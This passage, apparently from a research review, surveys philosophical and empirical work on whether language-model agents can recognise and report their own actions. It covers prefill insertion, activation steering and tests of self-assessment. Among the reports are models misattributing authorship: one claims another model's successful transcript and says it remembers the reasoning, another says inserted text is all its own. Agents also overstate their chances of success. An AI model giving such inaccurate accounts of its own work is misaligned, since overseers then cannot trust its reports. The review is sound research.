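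The agents meet the first four requirements in a very narrow setting, if comparing an echo with an intended symbol involves a prediction. They don't meet the fifth, because an agent had no way to report that its last message had gone wrong, even though a classifier could detect this from the agent's state.

### Could a language model qualify?

Several philosophers would not apply these tests to a language model, because they think it isn't an agent. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets out three conditions for autonomous agency: an agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, its goals must arise from what it needs to keep existing, and it must be the source of its interaction with its environment, not merely respond to it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, since it builds its own membrane, needs sugar to survive and regulates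 its own movement.

By these standards a language model does badly. Engineers build it and keep it running, its training objective comes from outside, and it stays idle until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models don't detect their mistakes unless someone prompts them to check.

That last point is weaker for an agent than for a chatbot. When a coding agent runs its tests, any failure message enters its context without the user asking about mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such feedback loops make the model more of a source of its interactions. They also grant that it would be hard to deny that language models are agents under a computational theory of mind, which defines mental states by how a system processes information. Their conclusion depends heavily on which theory of mind is right.

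The first two conditions still count against current language models, but they concern autonomous agency, not the ability to recognise one's own effects. Wu and Xiao's networks didn't maintain themselves, and researchers chose their reward, yet the networks responded selectively to errors in their own messages. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that a wrong message was an error only by the researchers' standards, because nothing was at stake for the networks. That may well be true, and it matters to whether a machine can care about what it does, but it doesn't prevent a machine from correctly recognising which effects were its own.

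*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a less demanding standard. It is meant to include people and cats but not electric doors, without requiring life or consciousness. In this model, three things always shape what an agent does: its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend), and its environment. The agent's actions also change all three. It starts with goals from a designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature", and later forms new ones. If an animal can get its first goals from evolution, getting them from a programmer doesn't by itself disqualify a machine.

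Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that no language-model system of the time met the threshold, but that two systems from 2023 had most of the parts. One was a simulated town in which a language model ran the characters. The characters stored their actions and the effects in memory, and used these memories to plan their days. When one character organised a Valentine's party, others accepted invitations and changed their plans. The other system was Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, write code and run real chemistry equipment, but started afresh after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argued that an agent could qualify if it had Coscientist's access to the world, the characters' memory and an ability to add to its own tools, and that such a system might exist by the time their paper appeared.

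Engineers can build towards this threshold, but meeting it wouldn't guarantee a sense of agency. The simulated characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or recalled events that had never happened. A system could have a rich individual history, form new goals from it and still be wrong about which events in that history it had caused.

### Does an agent need a body?

Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agency requires embodiment because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that something can be an agent within a limited world such as a simple game, but argues that a high level of agency requires direct experience of the physical world.

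A coding agent can also sense and manipulate a world, since it reads files, changes them and observes what the changes do. Either this counts as embodiment, and the requirement no longer excludes software, or the argument needs another reason why the world must be physical. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil chose the word "repertoire" over "embodiment" to avoid excluding artificial systems "without cause". But they think a simulation is too limited for genuine agency, because the effects of every possible action in it are already fixed.

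A better argument for bodies is about learning. Butz and colleagues point out that the easiest effects for an agent to predict are those on its own body, so it learns these first and then moves on to its surroundings. A body gives an agent constant feedback about what it has just done, whereas a language model gets no such feedback during pre-training.

Wu and Xiao's networks had no bodies, but they learned to monitor their messages when they received an echo, and did not when the echo was missing or unrelated. This suggests that feedback matters more than a body. So a language model's lack of a body is a reason to expect that pre-training alone won't give it a sense of agency, but not to expect the same of later training in which it works with files and tools.

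### Is agency a property at all?

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, as part of holding someone accountable. They reject the assumption, shared by the other positions, that agency is something an individual system has. The same chatbot can seem like an agent to one user and not to another. They therefore think it makes no sense to say that a system has "more" or "less" agency, and they warn that such talk could help companies shift blame onto their products.

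The warning is reasonable. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database and correctly reports "I did that", the report is useful for finding the fault, but who should pay for the damage still depends on laws, contracts and what people expect of the company.

But the argument doesn't apply to the functional requirements. How people regard an agent doesn't determine whether it responds when its own message is altered but not when its partner's is. Even if Timaite and Castelle are right about responsibility, a system's ability to identify its own effects can still be measured.

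Their objection to treating agency as a quantity does apply to some measurements. In *From Prediction to Self*, knowing the action removed 80.7% of the prediction error for one kind of signal and 99.5% for another. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the action relative to the signal, not to a stronger influence. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the two systems by "amount of agency" using these percentages.

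Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single scale but keep the idea of degrees. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals
- assigning expected values to actions
- choosing between actions
- planning and monitoring itself
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
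- doing all this without outside control

Together, these capacities make up a system's "agential profile". A sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle has a low agential profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Current AI agents rank higher on several capacities, although people still set most of the agents' goals.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree because they see a difference in kind between a system with some agent-like qualities and a real agent, which people might trust to act on its own. A profile of capacities can accommodate this concern, because a person deciding how much to trust a system can look at the capacities the job requires.

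A system could score well on all seven capacities in the profile and still be poor at self-attribution. A robot vacuum might expect a clean floor, find dirt and update its map without working out whether it missed a spot or someone walked in with dirty shoes. Learning from surprises requires comparing expectation with outcome, but not deciding who caused the difference. Researchers have to test for that ability separately, even in a system that plans and acts very well.

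### What the requirements leave open about experience

A machine could meet all five requirements without anyone knowing whether it felt anything. Philosophers call a hypothetical being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience a zombie. If zombies are possible, no test of function can establish that a machine has a felt sense of agency. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by what they do, would reply that a system with *all* the relevant functions would have the feeling too. But the five requirements may not cover all of those functions. Wu and Xiao say that their networks don't satisfy the full requirements of any theory of consciousness, although several of those theories require a system to represent some of its states as its own.

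Butz and colleagues discuss a second comparator that might link function to feeling. It would monitor the first comparator and gather evidence over time about whether the body and its actions are one's own. A model of this kind of inference predicts how strongly people say a rubber hand feels like their own. But this evidence is a correlation with people's reports, and Butz and colleagues accept that current models can't directly address human experience in a robot.

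A language model's reports would be even harder to interpret. People are usually only faintly aware of their own agency, as Legaspi and colleagues note, but they constantly write about their actions in the first person. A model trained on that writing can produce "I felt myself do it" whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to those words. Wu and Xiao trained their networks without human text partly so that any self-reference they found could not have been copied from people.

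## Can language models tell their own words from words put in their mouths?

A model's claim that it wrote something proves little by itself, but researchers can check the claim because they know which words the model produced. Some studies show a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. Others insert words the model didn't produce into its turn and look for a reaction, either in its answers to questions about those words or in its predictions of the words that follow.

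### Recognising a finished text

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task. But Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In 2025 Bai and colleagues found that models credited most texts to a few well-known model families, whoever had written them.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this disagreement to how each study posed the question. The team tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged one alone, and they tended to claim the text they rated higher. A strong model therefore seemed to recognise its own text when the other came from a weak model, but scored below chance when the other came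 from a stronger one. Quality doesn't explain everything, because for texts by equally strong models, estimated accuracy in one of the two-text formats was still above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations.

The test closest to an agent's situation presented a single text as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. The estimates for writers of equal strength in that test were all within five percentage points of chance.

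*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reports similar tests on code with Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5. The tests used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of its own texts that a model labels as its own and the share of other texts that it labels as not its own. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On single solutions, the five models scored between 49% and 58%.

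When Barkhordar and Thapa asked Claude Haiku to pick out its own code from a pair of solutions, it was right 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. Its solutions were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 such pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. After the researchers removed comments and type annotations and renamed the variables, most results fell to chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code still contained signs of authorship that the models did not use. Trained classifiers can also identify authorship from a model's internal activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), they performed about equally well at every layer after the first.

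*AwarenessBench* (2026) describes this kind of test as "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model cannot remember writing the text and has to judge by its style. People do something similar when they recognise their handwriting on a note they have forgotten. The tests are relevant to the requirement that a system correctly judge what it did, but even a perfect score would only show that a model can recognise its own style.

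Telling the two apart is too easy when the context window still records who wrote what. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to judge whether they had generated or received a word. They identified every word of their own because it was still in their context. Most of their mistakes about received words came from misreading the word. To find out whether a model can use anything besides the labels in its context, researchers have to make those labels false, as a prefill does.

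### Lower uncertainty on self-generated text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a reaction that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. Before each token, a model gives every possible token $v$ a probability $p_v$. The entropy of these predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. The higher figure is equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

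Chat replies and web pages differ in much more than their author, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also ran a closer comparison. Llama and four other models of 27 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers, so the result can't be due to one model writing more predictable text than the rest. The gap was largest when the text was in the Assistant's turn, but it remained when the same text was in the user's turn or had no chat formatting. Llama's base version, which had only been through pre-training, showed almost no gap.

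Asvin G. and Lindsey report that models' entropy is three to four times lower on text they generated themselves. That ratio can't hold for very small models, because models with about 2 billion parameters showed no gap. The gap grew with model size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters.

The developers of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, released versions from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the effect appears. The base version had no entropy gap. After training on example dialogues, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the Assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to the other formats, and a final stage of reinforcement learning widened the gap.

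This order is surprising because in the first two of those stages, a model learns from existing texts, not from what it has just written. Wu and Xiao's results suggested that feedback was essential, but OLMo developed at least an implicit sensitivity to its own text before it had such feedback. Asvin G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in the Assistant's turn, so its words there become less surprising, and unsurprising words lower its entropy further.

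They tested the last link in that chain. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given it. When a model reads words drawn from its own predictions, average surprise equals entropy. Words from another writer usually surprise it more. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise to a fixed text and measured the change in entropy, $\Delta H$, at the next position. The results roughly fitted

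$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar everywhere, but the constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. In chat, the model therefore became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the patterns that represent high or low surprise, entropy rose or fell accordingly, which shows that the representation of surprise affects the model's uncertainty.

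The model predicts words and compares its predictions with the actual words, which resembles the comparator model of human agency. But it does this for any text, including text it didn't write. Low surprise means that a text is predictable, possibly because the model has memorised it.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) shows that a model can find a text predictable without identifying it as its own. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy when reading well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never identified them as its own. It gave a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own one-sentence summaries. But it gave similar probabilities for summaries written by its base version, and only 5% for summaries it had written itself under the instruction "You are pirate". In this test, the model's answers seem to depend more on whether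 a text sounds like the Assistant than on whether the model wrote it.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

A system with a sense of agency also needs a trace of what it intended. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a trace using eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They collected 50 replies to each request from both Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base version. The post-trained model kept returning to the same few topics, while the base model's replies covered many. For all eight requests, the post-trained model's most common topic made up a larger share of its replies than the base model's did.

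This fits Shkolnikov's argument about the secret number. The model can't have settled on a different topic in each run before it began to write, but it can have settled on one that the request leads to nearly every time. The less usual topics in some runs must have come from the random draw of words.

The researchers then disrupted the model's plan by changing how its reply began. They paired each open-ended request with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few words of the model's reply to the specific request, "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of its reply to the open-ended one. The model had written these words itself, but it was unlikely to choose them in reply to the open-ended request. Over the next 300 or so tokens, its entropy was higher than when the same words followed the request for haggis. This happened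 in all eight subjects. In the base model the pattern reversed, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed down what the reply could be about.

The effect of a mismatch therefore lasts well beyond the inserted words. This is evidence of some trace of a plan, but a model might also be less certain because "Haggis is" makes an odd start to an answer about a food of its choice.

### Swapping the stored record of the prompt

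A more direct test changes the trace but leaves the visible text the same. This is possible because a language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it processes, and reuses them for later tokens instead of processing the whole prompt again. If researchers replace the stored results for the prompt, they change what the model can retrieve about it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer a question, check its answer for signs of this, and finish with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Asvin G. and Lindsey could make the model judge an answer it had written itself to be "prefilled".

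1. The model receives the request to think of a food and answers freely. Suppose it writes about pizza.
2. In a separate run, the model reads the request to describe haggis, which has the same number of tokens. The researchers save the stored results.
3. When the model has finished its answer about pizza and is about to examine it, the researchers replace the stored results for the first request with those for the haggis request. They don't touch the answer.
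4. The model examines the answer and concludes "prefilled", although every word was its own.

This worked in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap. The reverse also worked. When the researchers inserted "Haggis is" after the request to think of a food, the model usually detected the insertion. In the five subjects where it did so reliably, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the record of the haggis request, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

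Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended answer at the position of the prompt and compares this with what it finds in the actual answer. If so, the model meets the requirements of keeping a trace of an intention and comparing it with the result, at least for the topic of a short reply.

The first experiment may have a simpler explanation. The swap replaces everything the model has stored about the request, including what the user asked for. An answer about pizza is wrong for someone who asked about haggis, so the model could reach its verdict by comparing the answer with the request, without relying on any intention. This explanation works less well for the inserted "Haggis is", which the model flagged even though haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". Either the topic or the phrasing must have indicated that the model would have answered differently. The experiment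 doesn't fully separate the two, because the instructions had told the model to look for unnatural phrasing.

Asvin G. and Lindsey give two reasons to think that the verdict doesn't depend on the same signal of surprise that affects entropy. The swap changes the verdict even if it comes after the whole answer, so the deciding comparison must take place when the model is about to report, whereas the entropy effect is already present while the model reads and writes. They also split the effect of the swap into a part that lay along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise, and a remainder. Adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect on the verdict, while adding only the entropy and surprise part left the verdict unchanged.

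This split resembles the one between the feeling and the judgement of agency in people. One process runs all the time and affects what the model writes next, while the other starts when a question requires it. The resemblance is only functional, and the evidence for two mechanisms comes from one model and a few prompts.

### An inserted word and a planted thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had already tested nine Claude models with a single inserted word. Lindsey gave each model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

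Lindsey then recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the activations on the original sentence, so that the idea of bread was present before the inserted reply. The model now often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

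Three controls make the result more convincing:

- Planting the pattern for a random other word did not have the same effect, so interference alone doesn't make the model agree that it meant the word.
- Planting the pattern for "bread" after the inserted reply did not work either. The pattern had to be there before the word.
- Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the planted pattern hadn't overwritten what it was reading.

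The experiment closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's test with the cursor and the toys. In both, a matching thought shortly beforehand was enough to produce a claim of authorship for something someone else had caused. In models as in people, this mistake suggests that the judgment of authorship depends partly on the state before the action, and not only on how the result looks.

Of the models that showed the effect, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most strongly. Lindsey also leaves open how the model makes the comparison. It could retrieve a stored prediction of its own reply, or use its activations on the sentence to work out afresh what it would have said. The planted pattern could cause an error in either process, but only a stored prediction would be a retained intention in the full sense.

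### Noticing that something is odd

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) question how much models can tell about their own states. They examined another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers tell the model that they may plant a "thought" in its activations and ask whether it detects one. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought when there was none.

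Lederman and Mahowald repeated this with two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama in 31.7%. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of responses for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had planted. Correct answers also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify it, and then guess.

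Even detecting a planted thought requires careful controls. At many layers, planting a thought in Qwen made it as likely to report one in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where Qwen clearly reported planted thoughts in itself more often. At one of these layers, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

This matters for the inserted word because recognising an intention requires knowing its content. An agent that only senses something odd can't tell whether "bread" was the word it meant. Lindsey's control with random words partly addresses this, because the planted concept had to match the inserted word. But a match might only make "bread" seem to fit the context, without the model registering that it had planned to say it. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald argue that planted thoughts may keep affecting a model that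 doesn't recognise them as planted. They did not repeat the experiment with the inserted reply, so their results limit the conclusions that can be drawn from it but don't refute it.

### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Researchers can also test prefills without access to a model's activations. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that a model always answered the same way. They chose low-stakes questions because a model that backs away from an inserted plan to take over the world may be objecting to the plan rather than the insertion.

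Wang and colleagues then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn. In the main test, the model itself had been instructed to write the text, so its style was fairly familiar. They measured whether the model flagged the insertion when they asked about it afterwards, and whether its final answer moved away from the inserted position.

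Eight models had enough stable preferences to be tested. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of insertions in its reasoning, 35% at the start of an answer and 9% in an earlier turn, with no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% in its reasoning and 66% at the start of an answer, and its false alarm rate was 4% or less on answers and earlier turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 hardly ever flagged anything.

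These rates depend heavily on the question. The main version required an immediate answer. Under the most favourable version, Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. A model with a low rate may therefore have the information but not use it.

Across models and conditions, resisting an insertion had almost no correlation with detecting it (0.08). When the insertion was at the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases. When it was in an earlier turn, the model more often did the opposite. In 28% of cases, it returned to its own preference but then told the researchers that all the text was its own.

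Detection and resistance also depended on different things. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the insertions while keeping the argument the same. This greatly increased detection in the Claude models and had almost no effect on resistance. Whether the insertions argued for or against the model's preference had a large effect on resistance in all eight models and a smaller effect on detection.

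The difference between resisting inserted text and detecting it was even clearer in a further test with ethical questions and statements about seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the insertions in its reasoning, up from 48.7% on the everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell to 52.7%. It usually treated the inserted text as a trick question or its own mistake. After rejecting one inserted answer, for example, it said its first response had been "overthinking it".

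However, resistance is weak evidence that the model uses whether it wrote the preceding text to choose its next action, because a model with a stable preference for indie games will tend to return to that preference no matter who wrote the opposing argument.

Detection looks more like self-attribution, but much of it depends on style. When the researchers had Opus 4.5 write the insertions in imitation of five of its own ordinary answers, detection fell to 6% for insertions in its reasoning and to zero elsewhere. It flagged 93.2% of insertions rewritten in pirate dialect. When asked to explain its verdicts on inserted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mainly the visible tag that marked the text as reasoning. The model may have invented these explanations afterward, but they agree with the results of the rephrasing and imitation tests. They also show little sign of the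 stored intention suggested by the experiments on Llama.

### Transcripts of agents at work

Wang and colleagues then tested six models on transcripts from agents. For the coding part, each model first worked through 50 real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. The researchers then showed it complete transcripts, some its own and some by other models, and asked whether it had produced the previous messages and actions. Claude models did not have to distinguish themselves from other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy (chance is 50 per cent) for four wordings of the question, rounded to the nearest per cent.

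| Model | Plain question | No mention of insertion | Explains prefills, asks for reasoning | Explains prefills and the signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 53 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 54 | 52 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 77 | 81 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 55 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 42 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52 | 51 | 49 | 48 |

The Claude models clearly have some usable information, since scores near 80% are hard to get by luck. But a model with a dependable record of its own actions shouldn't fall from 80% to 52% because the wording changed. The ranking also changed with the type of transcript. On ordinary chats, GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the plain question and Opus 4.5 scored 52.3%.

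GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the agent in it had solved the problem. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Wang and colleagues suggest that these models confuse authorship with credit, or treat success as a sign of their own competence. This error is damaging because an agent most needs to recognise its own actions when something has gone wrong. Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" to nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful work.

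A software fault created another misleading cue. The program that reloaded the transcripts had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that people viewing the transcripts couldn't see. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

Models also seldom mention tampering unless asked. In a separate test, the researchers replaced one of the Assistant's turns in each conversation and asked 14 models to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. When the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced turns from original ones. But the tested models had not written the original turns either, so this measured whether they could spot a change of author, not whether they could recognise their own writing.

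Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the newest models in these experiments. Newer Claude models don't accept prefilled openings, so outside researchers have to test them with inserted earlier turns and complete transcripts.

None of this work covers the common case of an agent whose context is mostly tool output. Asvin G. and Lindsey used short questions and answers, and they don't know how the entropy effect behaves when a model's own text alternates with files, search results and error messages. They did find lower entropy on a model's own text outside the Assistant's turn. A coding agent that reopens a file might therefore predict its own lines with more confidence than lines a colleague wrote, but this needs testing on real files. Barkhordar and Thapa's results suggest that the agent would do poorly if asked which lines it wrote.

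Recognising its own text would cover only part of what an agent does. To know that its patch made the tests pass, an agent has to connect the result with what it changed and what else was happening at the time. A model could pass every test of authorship described here and still be unable to do this.

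## Do agents judge and report their own actions correctly?

A user who asks a coding agent to fix a bug relies on the agent to judge itself at three points. Before starting, it must estimate whether it can do the job. While working, it must choose actions that fit what it knows. When it stops, it must report what it did and whether the fix worked. Researchers can check all three, because they know which actions were possible, what the agent changed and whether the patch passed the tests.

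### Estimating success before starting

Models struggle to predict even a single reply of their own. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), they had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. When asked to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

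Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. A model's estimates can be too high on average. This is overconfidence, measured as the mean estimate minus the actual success rate. The estimates can also fail to separate the tasks the model will solve from those it won't. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. An agent that solves 35% of its tasks and estimates 35% every time isn't overconfident, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a user can't use its estimates to pick out the tasks it will solve.

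Every model was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract earned the model \$1 if it solved a programming task and lost it \$1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. All the models made approximately rational decisions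 given their own estimates of success, so their poor choices came from errors in those estimates.

In *Blind Spots* (2026), newer open models estimated their chances of success before starting tasks in a command-line terminal. On the harder of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 24 and 41 points. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score (the average squared difference between estimate and outcome) of 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Always answering 50% would score no worse than 0.25, so the small models' estimates were less accurate than that constant guess. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

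### Updating the estimate during the work

An agent that has read the code and run some tests should be better placed to predict the result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) states the aim precisely. At step $t$, the agent's confidence $c_t$ should satisfy

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far and $Y = 1$ means that the whole task eventually succeeds. The target is eventual success because a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

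Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 real software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

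In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern on 100 harder problems. They gave the unfinished work to a second instance of the same model and asked how likely the work was to succeed. Another instance judged the finished patch. The table gives the average estimates as percentages.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch |
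|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 |

The growing doubt moved the estimates towards the actual success rate or even below it, but they fell about as much for work that succeeded as for work that failed, and no AUROC in these three columns exceeded 0.64. The rebound at the end came from a separate reviewer that saw the patch but not the work that produced it. In all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, an instance that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the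 main risk. Another instance estimated 82% after seeing the patch, which failed.

On web research, final estimates are much more useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, but 0.85 at the last step. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to changes of direction, because early confidence often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 86.8% of runs. The finished patches may have been harder to judge because a patch can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer hasn't seen, whereas a research agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question.

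### Acting against available information

An agent might also know the relevant facts and still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a text maze. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model reasoned in text and then moved left, right, up or down. They analysed 3,194 of these decisions.

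They estimated what the model "believed" by training classifiers to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open from its internal activations. They estimated what it "wanted" from its moves, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that finds the values that would make the observed choices most likely. The belief-action gap compares the chosen move $a$ with the best available one:

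$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\,[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\,[g(T(s,a))]$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the decoded belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$, and $g$ is the inferred value of that state. Suppose the classifiers assign 80% probability to one cell and 20% to another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving left is worth 1 from either. If the model moves left, the gap is 0.6.

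The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. On states they hadn't seen in training, the classifiers identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after, so a clearer picture of the maze can't explain the smaller gap. The gap is also a rough measure. The researchers fitted separate values for the two conditions, and these predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random.

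In three decisions, the model moved into a wall, but when the researchers asked about the same grid in a separate run, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This shows that the model could work out that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so when it chose its move.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. The accuracy of the model's answers about the grid changed in only 14 of 682 such switches, so the model rarely switched moves because it had corrected a factual mistake. Its written reasoning had a much stronger influence. Inserting one sentence that said the second-choice move was correct always changed the preference when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5% of the time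 when that probability was 0.95 or above.

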